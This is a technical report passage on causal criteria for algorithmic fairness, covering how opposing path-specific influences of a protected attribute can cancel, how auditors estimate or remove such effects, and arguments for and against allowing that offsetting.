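A company hiring software engineers has two features for each applicant. One is a coding score, an allowed variable that gives men an extra point. It equals A + U, where U is ability and A = 1 for men. The other feature measures U without bias. In the first counterexample, the company gets this unbiased measure from samples of applicants' code and hires on it alone. In the second, the measure is an aptitude test, and the company subtracts it from the coding score.

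| Applicant | Coding score | Ability | Hired on ability | Hired on coding score minus ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able man | 2 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Less able man | 1 | 0 | No | Yes |
| Able woman | 1 | 1 | Yes | No |
| Less able woman | 0 | 0 | No | No |

The company that hires on ability treats the sexes identically. But among applicants with a coding score of 1, a tester finds that it hires all the women and none of the men. This comparison is misleading because men and women with that score differ in ability. The aggregate criterion avoids the mistake because setting everyone's coding score to 1 does not change their abilities.

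The other company hires every man and no woman. The only path from sex to the decision runs through the coding score, an allowed variable, so a tester who sorts influences by path exempts all of sex's influence. Dutta and colleagues find this unacceptable. A coding score of 0 or 2 reveals an applicant's sex and a score of 1 does not, so on average the score gives half a bit of information about sex. The decision gives one bit, which is more than the coding score alone can account for.

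This is a serious problem for the aggregate criterion too. Ability cancels out, leaving only sex to determine who is hired. But if the tester fixes the coding score at m, the result is m − U, which does not include sex. The net unmediated effect is therefore zero, and a company that hires only men passes. The company also satisfies justifiable fairness, since every path contains an allowed variable.

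Chockler and Halpern's proxy test would flag this company, because the coding score and the aptitude test together reveal sex. But it would also flag the company that hires on ability, which has the same two inputs. Plečko and Bareinboim's limit on permitted channels could distinguish the two companies if ability were the true outcome, because sex has no effect on ability and so should have none on the decision.

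### Six requirements for a measure

Dutta and colleagues use examples like these to derive six properties that a measure of non-exempt disparity should have. Non-exempt disparity is disparity that the allowed variables do not excuse. The table compares these properties with how the net unmediated effect behaves when calculated for each person.

| Desired property of the measure | Does the net unmediated effect have it? |
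|---|---|
| Zero if the attribute has no total influence on the output | No: the impulsivity bank approves everyone but fails when salary is allowed |
| Positive if the output has unique information about the attribute that the allowed variables lack | No: it is zero for the company that hires only men |
| Positive for the job advertisement | Yes |
| Equal to the total disparity if nothing is allowed | Yes, in that each is zero when the other is |
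| Never higher after another variable becomes allowed | No: allowing salary makes the impulsivity bank fail |
| Zero if every feature is allowed | Yes |

The second half of the third property requires the measure to be zero when the attribute affects the output only through the allowed variables and no hidden factor separately affects both those variables and the output. In the case of the company that hires only men, the hidden factor is ability, which affects the coding score and also affects the decision through the aptitude test.

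The measure that Dutta and colleagues propose uses partial information decomposition, which divides the information that two variables carry about a third into four parts: information unique to the first variable, information unique to the second, redundant information that either one supplies, and synergistic information that only both together reveal. For the company that hires on ability, comparing applicants with equal coding scores seems to show half a bit of disparity, but all of it is synergistic. The decision alone carries no information about sex, so its unique information is zero, which is the result Dutta and colleagues want.

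Unique information alone would also be zero for the job advertisement, where skill masks the influence of sex. Dutta and colleagues therefore bring in the hidden background factors. They divide these into two groups, Uₐ and U_b, and calculate

min Uni((A, Uₐ) : (Ŷ, U_b) | M)

where Uni(X : Y | M) is the information about X that is in Y but not in M, and the minimum is over all ways of dividing the factors. For the advertisement with coding skill allowed, the result is 1 bit. The measure has all six properties, but Dutta and colleagues grant that other measures could have them too, and that computing theirs requires the true causal model.

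They also prove that no measure calculated from the observed data alone can have all six. The proof uses two companies. In the equations below, ⊕ gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 otherwise, and A and U are independent coin tosses.

| | Allowed variable | Decision | Decision in terms of causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First company | M = A ⊕ U | M ⊕ A | U |
| Second company | M = U | M ⊕ A | A ⊕ U |

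At the first company, the attribute's influence along the allowed path through M cancels its direct influence, so the attribute affects nobody's decision. The second company is the job advertiser again, where the attribute's influence harms half the women and favours the other half. Both companies produce exactly the same data on A, M and the decision, yet the measure has to be zero for the first and positive for the second.

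The aggregate criterion does not have to distinguish between these companies. If the tester fixes M and switches A, the decision flips at both, so both fail. The drawback is that the first company fails even though nobody's decision there depends on the protected attribute.

### Which criterion accepts which cancellation

The next table uses one example of each kind of cancellation. The corrected interview score has two opposing bypassing paths and no allowed variables. In the job advertisement example, some people gain and others lose. It also has no allowed variables, and the company records sex and skill separately. In the impulsivity bank example, an allowed path through salary offsets a bypassing path.

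Two of the criteria need a baseline group in the bank example. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) defines the unfair effect as the average effect along a chosen set of paths, taken together and measured from A = 0. This effect is zero if the men are the baseline, because their high salaries stay fixed, but if the women are the baseline, the bank refuses all of them after the switch. The probability of individual unfairness depends on the baseline in the same way.

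| Criterion | Interview score | Job advertisement | Impulsivity bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate criterion for each person | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| K-fairness | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Average effect along all bypassing paths together | Accepts | Accepts | Depends on baseline |
| Probability of individual unfairness | Accepts | Rejects | Depends on baseline |
| Justifiable fairness | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
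| Each bypassing path separately, for each person | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| Counterfactual fairness | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| Measure of Dutta and colleagues | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |

Four of these criteria let influences cancel within a person but not between people. The choice among them depends on whether an influence the regulator has excused may still compensate for one she has not.

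## Measuring and removing the net unmediated effect

The earlier examples gave the equations, so switching the protected attribute took only arithmetic. A real auditor must work out the effect using records of past decisions, access to the software, or both.

### Estimating the effect from records

Suppose 200 majority applicants and 200 minority applicants ask a bank for loans, and salary is the only allowed variable.

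| Salary | Majority approved | Minority approved | Difference in points | Share of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80 of 100 (80%) | 34 of 50 (68%) | −12 | 50% |
| Low | 50 of 100 (50%) | 51 of 150 (34%) | −16 | 50% |

If nothing distorts the comparison, Pearl's mediation formula gives the average natural direct effect:

Σm [E(Ŷ | A = 1, m) − E(Ŷ | A = 0, m)] P(m | A = 0)

At each salary m, the auditor takes the difference between the two approval rates, weights it by the share of majority applicants who earn that salary, and adds up the results. Here the sum is 0.5 × (−12) + 0.5 × (−16) = −14. If the bank treated majority applicants as it treats minority applicants and their salaries stayed the same, their approval rate would fall by 14 points. The whole gap in approval rates is larger, at 22.5 points (65% against 42.5%), because minority applicants also earn less.

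The effect itself is defined by interventions, but the formula uses only averages that the auditor can observe. Replacing one with the other requires several assumptions:

- Nothing affects both race and salary, or both race and the decision.
- No unrecorded factor, such as education, affects both salary and the decision. If the records include education and race does not affect it, the auditor can apply the formula at each level of education and average the results.
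- Race does not affect anything that in turn affects both salary and the decision.
- The records include minority applicants at every salary that majority applicants have.

The last assumption is called positivity or overlap. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* gives the extreme case of a college that has only ever had male applicants. The college might treat women very differently, but its records would contain no evidence of this.

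When the assumptions hold, the aggregate test saves the auditor a lot of work. The table has no columns for the neighbourhood default rate or the counselling programme, but if race affects approval through either, the minority's approval rates of 68% and 34% already reflect that effect. A path-by-path auditor would have to record both variables and estimate how race affects each one and how each one affects the bank's decision. An auditor who uses the aggregate test does not need to know that these variables exist, as long as neither also affects salary.

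### When a forbidden variable affects an allowed one

In an example from Salimi and colleagues, a college admits people based on their hobbies. This breaks the third assumption, because hobbies also influence the choice of department, which is the allowed variable. We therefore cannot determine the natural direct effect from any amount of data.

To see why, imagine a college with two departments, each suited to a different hobby. Half the men and half the women have one hobby, and the rest have the other. In each sex, 80% apply to the department that suits their hobby, and the college admits those applicants and rejects the rest. These figures could arise if sex has no effect on hobbies. They could also arise if every applicant would have had the other hobby had their sex been different.

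| | Sex does not affect hobbies | Switching sex changes everyone's hobby |
|---|---|---|
| Men admitted | 80% | 80% |
| Women admitted | 80% | 80% |
| Natural direct effect | 0 | −60 points |
| Controlled direct effect in either department | 0 | 0 |

In the second case, switching a man's sex changes his hobby while his department stays the same. The 80% who suited their department no longer do, and only the other 20% get in. Both explanations produce the same records, and an auditor could not tell them apart even with an experiment that assigned sex at random. The auditor would have to know which hobby the same person would have had as a man and as a woman, and nobody can observe both.

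The controlled direct effect does not need this information, because it assigns everyone to a department instead of leaving them in the one they chose. If H stands for hobbies, the auditor can calculate

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | do(A = a), do(M = m)) = Σh Pr(Ŷ = 1 | a, m, h) Pr(h | a)

Here Pr(h | a) is the proportion of all men or all women who have hobby h, not just among those who applied to department m. Salimi and colleagues use this calculation to show that the college in their example is unfair. But the auditor needs a record of everyone's hobbies to do it. So with the aggregate test, the auditor can skip measuring a forbidden variable only if it does not affect an allowed one.

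### What the Berkeley records can show

Peter Bickel and his colleagues, who first analysed the Berkeley admissions in 1975, looked for discrimination by comparing men and women within each department. If no hidden factor affects both the choice of department and admission, a college that fails this test is unfair, but one that passes it may be unfair too. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* gives an example with two equations:

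M = A ⊕ V

Ŷ = A ⊕ M ⊕ U

As before, ⊕ gives 1 if its inputs differ and 0 otherwise. U is a fair coin toss, and V equals 1 less than half the time. Because of the coin toss, every department admits half its men and half its women, so the college passes. But sex has a direct arrow to admission, and changing any applicant's sex while keeping the department fixed reverses the decision. The paper concludes that when a college passes the test, its fairness is "undecidable".

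The test fails if a hidden cause influences both which department people choose and whether they get in. The statistician William Kruskal raised this objection to Bickel at the time, with state of residence as his example. The paper adds technical skill as another possible example. To allow for such causes, it uses a weaker test from the study of instrumental variables, which are used to estimate effects despite hidden causes.

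The reasoning starts from a college that ignores sex once someone has chosen a department. Each applicant is then a person whom department d would either admit or reject, and these two kinds of people are equally common among men and women. Men who applied to d and got in are all of the first kind. Women who applied to d and were unsuccessful are all of the second kind. The two shares therefore cannot add up to more than 1:

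Pr(M = d, Ŷ = 1 | man) + Pr(M = d, Ŷ = 0 | woman) ≤ 1

The same must hold with the sexes exchanged. A violation would show that sex affects admission directly, assuming no hidden factor is connected with sex itself. The paper tested the inequality on Berkeley's six largest departments by drawing a million sets of probabilities compatible with the data. None violated it, so the data almost certainly satisfy it.

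This is much less reassuring than it sounds. The estimated sums were all below 0.4, so the shares of men and of women who applied to any given department add up to less than 0.8. Berkeley would therefore have passed even if it had admitted every man and rejected every woman, because the sums would still have been below 1. In theory, a hidden factor could have led every man to apply where he would get in and every woman to apply where she would not. With sums this small, the paper's bounds on the controlled direct effect extend from below −60 to above +60 percentage points in every department.

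The paper reports the same problem in data on 5,239 doctoral students at a Dutch university, where 6.57% of the men and 3.68% of the women graduated with distinction. The gap remains among students in the same field, so an auditor who rules out hidden common causes would find the university unfair, but one who allows for a hidden factor that affects both field and distinction would have to call the case undecidable.

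### Bounds on a criminal risk score

Narrower bounds usually require stronger assumptions. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* uses an algorithm to find causal graphs that fit the data, then removes arrows that make no sense, such as one from criminal record to race. It then samples many models that fit both the data and the graph, and reports the range containing 95% of the resulting effects. In a simulation with 50,000 cases, these ranges contained the true effects.

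The paper then applies the method to COMPAS, Northpointe's tool for predicting reoffending, and counts a risk score above 5 out of 10 as high. African-American defendants are about 25 percentage points more likely than others to get a high score. The paper attributes the whole difference to common causes, with a range of 23.5 to 27.7 percentage points. It reports the direct and indirect effects of race as exactly zero. These zeros had to follow from the graph the algorithm produced, which has no directed path from race to the score, and were not measured.

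Plečko and Bareinboim used a different graph when they found 13.7 points of forbidden racial influence in Northpointe's predictions. The two papers also code race differently and use different versions of the prediction, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. But Bareinboim co-wrote both, and in one of them the choice of graph alone ruled out any effect of race. An auditor who reports an effect of zero should say whether it came from the data or from the graph.

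For age, the graph does contain a direct arrow. Making defendants under 30 older changes their chance of a high score by between −23.5 and +0.1 points. Making the older defendants younger raises theirs by between 3.3 and 45.1 points. Both results suggest that the tool directly favours older people. But the paper's estimate of the same path for all defendants together is between −0.4 and +9.8 points, which weakly suggests the opposite. Given these ranges, the data do not establish the direction of the effect or whether opposing influences cancel.

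### Running the software

An auditor who can run the classifier doesn't have to estimate how it responds to its inputs. Chockler and Halpern's regulator takes a real application, changes the sensitive data and recalculates the inputs using the rule the bank has disclosed. The regulator then restores the allowed inputs to their original values and compares the new decision with the original one. This gives an answer for each person without needing a minority applicant with the same salary. However, the bank's rule has to capture how the other inputs depend on race, and it often won't, as with religious holidays.

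Chockler and Halpern prove that certifying the software for every possible applicant is co-NP-complete. They take any logical formula φ and imagine a bank with one sensitive variable. The bank approves everyone whose variable is 0, and approves those whose variable is 1 only if their other features make φ true. With no allowed variables, the bank is fair exactly when φ is true for every combination of features, and checking that is a standard co-NP-complete problem. Certification is therefore hard even with a single two-valued sensitive variable.

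Checking one applicant is much easier. If the law recognised two sexes, six races and ten religions, the regulator would need to run the classifier 120 times, once for each combination. Chockler and Halpern suggest doing this for a large sample of the people who actually apply. If switching these attributes would change the decision for 1% of applicants, a random sample of 500 would miss all of them with probability 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. The sample would probably miss a rule that harmed one applicant in 100,000, but the regulator could quickly check that applicant's case if they complained.

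This plan depends on the regulator having honest data. She would start with the bank's training data and later check samples of its applicants, because a bank could pass the first check by leaving out revealing cases. Chockler and Halpern expect testing for proxies to be fast enough too, but they leave that to future work.

### An audit of money-laundering detectors

An auditor who can run the classifier may still have to estimate how the protected attribute affects the allowed variable. Multerer, Inchingolo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms* for software that flags suspicious bank transfers. They used a synthetic dataset of about 5.1 million transactions, 0.1% of them suspicious. The protected attribute was the country of the sending account, and the allowed variable measured how often and how much the account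 paid. They used a regression model to estimate how this measure depended on the country.

They trained three classifiers with and without these two features. XGBoost combines many decision trees, while GIN and PNA are neural networks that use the network of payments between accounts. The F1 score in the table runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a classifier finds more of the suspicious transfers and flags fewer innocent ones. The direct effects compare 21 countries with the United States, as a multiple of the rate at which the classifier would flag transfers if they all came from the United States.

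| Classifier | F1 without the two features | F1 with them | Median direct effect | Range of direct effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.15 | 0.19 | −0.01 | −0.53 to 0.43 |
| GIN | 0.20 | 0.42 | −0.14 | −0.79 to 5.90 |
| PNA | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.09 | −0.14 to 0.46 |

GIN improved most in accuracy and also depended most on country. PNA was both more accurate and less dependent on country than GIN, although Multerer and colleagues see GIN's result as a trade-off between accuracy and fairness. GIN's median direct effect is close to zero only because it lies between large positive and large negative effects.

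In some countries, GIN's direct effect almost cancelled the effect through payment behaviour.

| Sending country | Direct effect | Effect through payment behaviour | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | +0.88 | −0.82 | +0.06 |
| France | +1.71 | −1.41 | +0.29 |
| Saudi Arabia | +5.90 | −1.46 | +4.44 |

The data are synthetic, so these figures do not describe the real countries. They show that allowed and bypassing influences can nearly cancel in a trained classifier without anyone intending it. An auditor who measured only the total effect would have thought that GIN treated Finnish accounts almost like American ones. The aggregate criterion detects the difference because it excludes allowed influences, which could otherwise offset the bypassing ones.

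The audit may still have missed some of the unmediated effect. Multerer and colleagues assumed that country affects none of the other features, though they acknowledge that it probably does. When they switched the country, they therefore left features such as currency unchanged. Yet they had inferred some banks' countries from the currency those banks used most. The direct effect therefore omits any influence that country has on flagging through currency, even though currency was not an allowed variable. One account's country can also affect how the classifier treats its neighbours in the network. Multerer and colleagues changed the country of all the relevant accounts at once, so they did not measure the effect of changing a single customer's country.

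### Penalising the effect during training

One way to remove the effect is to make it costly for the model to learn. In 2020, Di Stefano and colleagues trained models to minimise

(1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × penalty

where λ sets the importance of fairness. Their penalty uses the propensity score, which is the probability that someone with a given set of features belongs to the protected group. At each step of training, a simple regression estimates how the model's scores depend on group and propensity. The penalty grows if people with the same propensity get different scores depending on their group. It also grows if scores depend on propensity more strongly than they would if the recorded outcomes contained no direct effect.

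Di Stefano and colleagues leave the protected attribute out of their models' inputs and treat every input as allowed. Switching the attribute with the inputs fixed could therefore never change a score, even without the penalty. But if past decisions were biased, a model can still copy the bias by using its inputs as proxies for the attribute, and the penalty addresses this problem. In a synthetic test, they included two proxies that had no effect on the true outcome, and the penalty moved the model's weights on them towards zero.

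They also tried the method on census data, to predict whether people earn over $50,000, with gender as the protected attribute, and on credit data from Experian, to predict who will repay, with age as the protected attribute. The table compares models trained without the penalty to models trained with the largest λ. Performance means accuracy for the census data and precision for the credit data. The gap is the difference between the groups' rates of favourable predictions.

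| Data and model | Performance | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Census, XGBoost | 0.85 to 0.83 | 0.10 to 0.06 |
| Census, logistic regression | 0.82 to 0.81 | 0.09 to 0.07 |
| Credit, XGBoost | 0.96 to 0.89 | 0.28 to 0.09 |
| Credit, logistic regression | 0.86 to 0.85 | 0.05 to 0.04 |

The largest reduction in the gap came with the largest loss of performance. Di Stefano and colleagues suspect that logistic regression changed so little because it is too simple to reconstruct the attribute from the other features. The gap also includes influences they would allow, so it is only a rough measure of the direct effect. The regression's estimates of the group difference approached zero, which is better evidence about that effect.

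This method removes only the sum of the unmediated influences. The regression estimates one difference between the groups at each propensity, so opposing influences cancel before the penalty applies. Gains for some people also cancel losses for others with the same propensity.

### Repairing the training data

Salimi and colleagues change the data instead of the training. They add and delete as few records as possible to make the outcome statistically independent of everything else among people with the same values of the allowed variables. Suppose one department's records show 8 chess players, of whom 6 were admitted, and 4 dancers, of whom 2 were admitted. Adding a rejected chess player and deleting a rejected dancer changes the figures to 6 of 9 and 2 of 3, so both groups have an admission rate of two thirds. Hobbies then don't help a classifier trained on these records predict admission.

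Finding the smallest repair is NP-hard, so Salimi and colleagues convert the task into standard problems that have good software. On the same census data, their most flexible version removed almost half of the discrimination and lowered accuracy by 1%.

A complete repair removes every bypassing path. In the original loan model, the score would stop depending on both the neighbourhood default rate and the programme record, even though their effects on it cancel. A complete repair guarantees justifiable fairness for any classifier that predicts the repaired outcomes well, and nobody needs to know the causal graph. Training on the allowed variables alone is simpler and gives the same guarantee, but Salimi and colleagues found that dropping even one of the other variables can hurt accuracy. It also doesn't help an organisation that wants to publish its data with all the variables. After a perfect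 repair, though, the most accurate classifier would ignore the forbidden variables anyway, so at least some of the accuracy that a partial repair preserves may come from the discrimination it leaves in place.

*CausalPre*, from 2025, also aims for justifiable fairness, but it estimates a fair distribution of the data and generates new training data from it. It too aims to close every bypassing path, including those whose influences offset each other.

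### Minimising error under a constraint

The 2024 paper *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* looks for the most accurate predictions whose average unfair effect is zero. If accuracy means a small squared error and salary is the only allowed variable, the solution changes the best unconstrained prediction r(a, m) as follows:

r*(a, m) = r(a, m) − k · c(a, m)

c(1, m) = P(m | A = 0) / P(A = 1, m)

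c(0, m) = −1 / P(A = 0)

The number k is the value that makes the average effect zero. Suppose the bank with 400 applicants trains a model on its past decisions. The best unconstrained prediction for each group is its past approval rate, the effect is −14 points, and k is −0.03.

| Applicants | Prediction before | Prediction after |
|---|---|---|
| Majority, high salary | 80% | 74% |
| Minority, high salary | 68% | 80% |
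| Majority, low salary | 50% | 44% |
| Minority, low salary | 34% | 38% |

At first, minority applicants had lower scores at both salaries. Now those with high salaries score 6 points more than comparable majority applicants, and those with low salaries score 6 points less. The average natural direct effect is 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−6) = 0, so the model satisfies the constraint, although it still favours some minority applicants and disadvantages others. The formula gives the high salary half the weight because half the majority earns it, but the minority has only 50 high earners, so raising their scores adds little to the total error.

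Most minority applicants have low salaries. If we measure the effect over these applicants, treating them as majority applicants would still raise their average score by 3 points. The method therefore removes only the effect summed over paths and people, measured in one direction. To prevent the result in the table, the bank would have to require a zero effect at each salary and lose some more accuracy.

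### A theorem about the cost of causal fairness

In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Hamed Nilforoshan, Johann Gaebler and colleagues prove that constraints of this kind usually lead to a worse outcome in the view of everyone involved. They consider a college that can admit only a certain share of its applicants. Its decision makers disagree about how much diversity matters, but they agree about which applicants are worth admitting at all and how to rank applicants within each racial group. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if every decision maker prefers another policy that stays within the college's admissions limit.

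The theorem states that, for almost every distribution of applicants, any policy that satisfies path-specific fairness is strongly Pareto dominated. In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, the best policies under several causal definitions of fairness produced fewer graduates and less diversity than the college could have had without those constraints.

Nilforoshan and colleagues define path-specific fairness using a set of recorded features, W. Among applicants with the same W, the average decision must not change when race switches along the chosen paths. The theorem has two main conditions. First, W must have a finite number of possible values, and at least two must occur in every racial group. Second, an applicant's worth to the college as a member of one group must not determine their worth as a member of another; formally, these quantities must have a joint probability density.

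Nilforoshan and colleagues do not discuss the aggregate criterion by name, but if the chosen paths are all the bypassing ones, the theorem covers some versions of it:

- It covers a requirement that the average effect be zero among people with the same allowed variables, if those variables have at least two values.
- It covers Chockler and Halpern's requirement that nobody's decision change, because the average then stays the same in every class of applicants.
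- It does not cover a single average over the whole population, because W then has only one value.

The second condition must still hold in each case. It fails for a college where the direct arrow is the only bypassing path and department is the only other feature, because department then determines an applicant's worth in either group. Such a college can satisfy the aggregate criterion by ignoring race within each department, and the theorem does not imply that this is wasteful.

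A second theorem in the paper shows that fairness can even require the college to admit people by lottery when W includes every recorded feature. Suppose the college records only race and test scores, and switching race could give an applicant any other score. Take the applicants with the highest chance of admission. Fairness requires this chance to equal the average chance over all the scores they might have had in another group. An average can equal the maximum only if every value in it is the maximum, so everyone in that other group has the same chance. The same argument extends this to all applicants.

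When some variables are allowed, the argument applies among people who have the same values for those variables. Among these people, decisions can depend only on features that the switch does not change. If salary is the bank's only such feature, the bank can use only salary. It would have to stop using the neighbourhood default rate and the programme record, so there would be no influences left to cancel.

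The loan model avoids this conclusion because race shifts the default rate by exactly three and the programme record by exactly two for every applicant, so switching an applicant's race cannot produce every combination of the two. Nilforoshan and colleagues mention a similar exception, where race changes every test score by the same constant and the college can be fair by setting thresholds that differ by that constant. They expect such uniform effects to be rare. If they are right, few real classifiers can make opposing influences cancel for every kind of applicant, and a net effect of zero will usually be an average over people who gain and people who lose.

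## Arguments for and against letting influences offset each other

Suppose an auditor has established that the net unmediated effect is zero for every applicant, even though race lowered minority applicants' scores along one path and raised them along another. Philosophers have written little that directly answers whether those applicants still have a complaint. Weinberger (2024), in *Discrimination Through the Lens of Philosophy of Science*, remarks that whether path-specific effects should measure discrimination at all still "calls for sustained philosophical analysis", and that the scholars who treat discrimination as a direct effect have yet to defend that view systematically. Some of the arguments on both sides were therefore constructed for this report, from premises that published authors hold or examples they give.

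### The decision is what reaches the person

A complaint of discrimination is about how someone was treated, and the treatment an applicant receives from a classifier is its output. If her score would have been the same whatever her race, her race did not make her treatment worse. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* holds that a person suffers direct racial discrimination only if her race caused her worse treatment, so by that standard this applicant did not suffer it. Dutta and colleagues take a similar view of proxies that cancel inside a model, and Di Bello and colleagues apply the same reasoning to an innocent defendant's risk of conviction.

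A critic can dispute the word "caused". If Hitchcock is right that a cause has component effects as well as a net effect, race did cause a six-point loss through the neighbourhood in the loan model. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* describes a similar proposal by Maya Sen and Omar Wasow, in which race has several constituents and discrimination occurs if any one of them causes worse treatment. But the treatment still has to be worse, and the applicant's score is no worse. The critic must therefore count the six-point loss itself as treatment. That is reasonable if the loss has an effect apart from the total, for example if the bank sells its neighbourhood ratings to lenders who never look at counselling records.

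A more damaging reply is that the offset can require extra work from one group. Minority applicants in the loan model earn their six points by spending evenings in a credit-counselling programme, while majority applicants get the same score without doing so. The net effect is still zero because the equations include the points but not the evenings. By contrast, applicants do no extra work when an employer subtracts the interviewers' bias from a score.

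### Correcting a biased measurement

Throwing away the interview score would also remove the interviewers' bias, but it would lose what the interview revealed about ability. Subtracting the bias from the score is therefore the employer's best option, but a path-by-path criterion forbids it because the attribute would then influence the decision along a second path.

Chiappa and Gillam accept much of this argument. Their method corrects observations that the protected attribute has adversely affected and bases the decision on the corrected values, to keep the fair information in those observations. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) says that causal definitions of fairness in general focus attention on how to compensate for causal influences at decision time.

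One argument against offsetting is that anyone can call an adjustment a correction. Lam (2024), in *A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness*, draws the causal graph for affirmative action, where a positive direct effect of race offsets a negative effect through biased records and makes the decision fair. Lam then reverses the signs. In this version, an advantaged group believes that past favours have inflated a disadvantaged group's records, and marks down that group's members to compensate. Lam calls this "fairness through supremacism" and suggests that it might explain why American employers in a well-known experiment preferred résumés with white-sounding names to otherwise identical ones.

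The aggregate criterion gives some protection against a false belief that a group's records are inflated. If the records are not higher at all, the deduction has nothing to cancel, so the net effect is negative and the classifier fails. But if the records are higher because members of the group really are better qualified, the deduction cancels a genuine advantage and the classifier passes, unless qualifications are an allowed variable. Raising scores by mistake can also hurt the people it is meant to help. Lam points out that if a borrower's poor record is accurate, raising her score may only lead to a loan she cannot repay.

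Lung tests are a real example of influences offsetting each other. Doctors compare the amount of air a patient can blow out with the amount expected from a healthy person. Race-specific equations set a lower expected value for Black patients. If being Black lowers the reading by some amount c and the equation lowers the expected value by the same c, race cancels out of the result. The equation then passes the aggregate criterion when no variables are allowed. But if the lower readings come from polluted air or poor childhood health, the equation hides the damage. If the reading is an allowed variable, the race-specific equation fails by c, and an equation that ignores race passes.

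*What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (2026) reports that medical societies have removed race from their equations for lung function, kidney function and cardiovascular risk. It also reports that either removing or adding race can reduce bias, depending on the algorithm, and that an algorithm can worsen disparities whether or not it includes race. The medical evidence therefore does not favour a general rule against opposing influences, but it does suggest that anyone who adds an opposing influence should have to show what error it corrects.

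*Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations* (2025) proposes looking for the individual characteristics that race stands in for, by building models that leave out each demographic variable in turn and comparing them with the race-adjusted equations on familiar and unfamiliar populations. Replacing race successfully would mean judging patients by their own characteristics instead of a group average. But the new equation might not satisfy a path-by-path criterion, because if race affects the new characteristic, race still lowers the expected value along one path and the reading along another.

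### Removing one path can make matters worse

Suppose a regulator finds that the bank in the loan model uses counselling records, which race affects, and orders it to stop. The score becomes R = S − 2N. The neighbourhood default rate still lowers every minority applicant's score by six points, so the net unmediated effect goes from 0 to −6, and the total effect from −2 to −8. If the regulator had instead ordered the bank to stop using the default rate, the net effect would have been +6. Either order removes a forbidden influence but creates a racial disparity among people with the same salary.

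Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, give a general reason against offsetting. They borrow a distinction from political philosophy between ideal theory, which starts by describing a perfectly just world, and non-ideal theory, which starts from actual injustices and their causes. A policy that closes one gap between the actual world and the just one without regard to the gap's causes can make the injustice worse, yet an ideal theorist may be tempted to approve it. Their example is the argument that, since a just society would ignore race, governments should end race-conscious policies now, including those that address past discrimination.

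Fazelpour and Lipton regard most fairness metrics, including causal ones, as small exercises in ideal theory. They do not defend the aggregate criterion, and the argument for cancellation that draws on their point is this report's own.

A supporter of path-by-path tests can answer that the criterion requires the bank to remove both influences, after which the net effect is zero again. That is correct, so the argument only counts against partial compliance. But partial compliance is likely, because auditors discover influences one at a time. An explicit adjustment for race appears in the formula and is therefore easier to find than a proxy, so auditors will often find the correction before the bias. A sensible regulator would calculate the net effect of each removal before ordering it. She would then be using the sum of the influences to choose a remedy, even if she thinks each path was wrong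 in itself.

### How finely the graph is drawn

Merging the default rate and the programme record into one variable changed the path-by-path verdict on the loan model. The default rate could hide a similar split. Consider a simpler bank with the rule R = S − 2N. In its town, race has no effect on a neighbourhood's default rate, so the graph has no arrow from A to N. A more detailed study then splits the default rate into two parts:

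N = N1 + N2

N1 = 3A

N2 = −3A

N1 might be the extra defaults on expensive loans that lenders market in minority districts, and N2 might be the defaults that local savings clubs prevent, counted as a negative number. The new graph has two paths from race to the score, with effects of −6 and +6, so the net effect is still 0. The bank passes a path-by-path test before the study and fails it afterwards, though it has changed nothing.

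The first graph is defensible. The score depends on N1 and N2 only through their sum, so the graph meets the condition of causal consistency from *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*. *Causal Fairness Analysis* proves a related result, that adding detail about the causal structure among the mediators does not change its whole-group measures of the direct effect or of the indirect effect through all the mediators together.

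Influences can also offset each other in tests that separate the direct channel from the indirect one. A reader commenting on Jessica Hullman's blog post *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML…* asks whether one can always add more mediators until every direct effect disappears. The employer whose classifier subtracts five points from women through work-history gaps and adds five directly fails the test that Zhang and colleagues use. But if someone redraws the direct arrow as a path through the first name on the application form, and treats names as a redlining attribute, both influences belong to the indirect channel, where they cancel, and the employer passes.

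The best reply is to choose the level of detail on moral or practical grounds, for example by counting only the inputs that the classifier receives separately. A bank that uses N1 and N2 as separate inputs would then fail, while a bank that uses their sum would pass. A defender could accept this because the first bank chose a weight for each part. But that bank could pass by adding the two columns together before the audit, without changing any of its decisions. Dutta and colleagues discuss an earlier approach, called proxy use, which looks for proxies among the visible parts of a program, such as a decision tree. This requires access to the program's workings, whereas Dutta and colleagues want a measure that also applies to models whose workings are hard to interpret.

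A regulator who applies the aggregate criterion can ignore how finely the forbidden variables are divided, but she has to be careful about how she divides the allowed ones. If she allows N, both N1 and N2 stay fixed and the net effect is zero. If she allows only N1, switching race changes N2 and raises the score by six points.

### One wrong may not excuse another

Suppose a shopkeeper overcharges a customer by six pounds because of her accent, then accidentally gives her six pounds too much change. She is no poorer, but he still cheated her. Similarly, a bank that takes six points off an applicant's score because of her race has wronged her, even if she gains six points from an unrelated source. This argument is original to this report, but *Causal Fairness Analysis* contains a similar example.

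A startup sets salaries by performance, and an executive's unconscious bias also raises men's pay. With X = 1 for men, W for performance and Y for salary, the equations are

W = −X + U_W

Y = X + W + U_Y

Women perform one unit better, and the bias gives men one unit more, so everybody earns U_W + U_Y. Each employee would earn the same if their sex had been different. Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that the company still discriminates directly against women, whose better work should have earned them more.

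The verdict on the company is convincing, but the example is an objection to counterfactual fairness, which exempts no variables. Performance is a good reason to pay someone more. If it is an allowed variable, changing a woman to a man while holding her performance fixed raises her salary by one unit, so the company fails the aggregate criterion. The example therefore shows the danger of leaving merit off the list of allowed variables.

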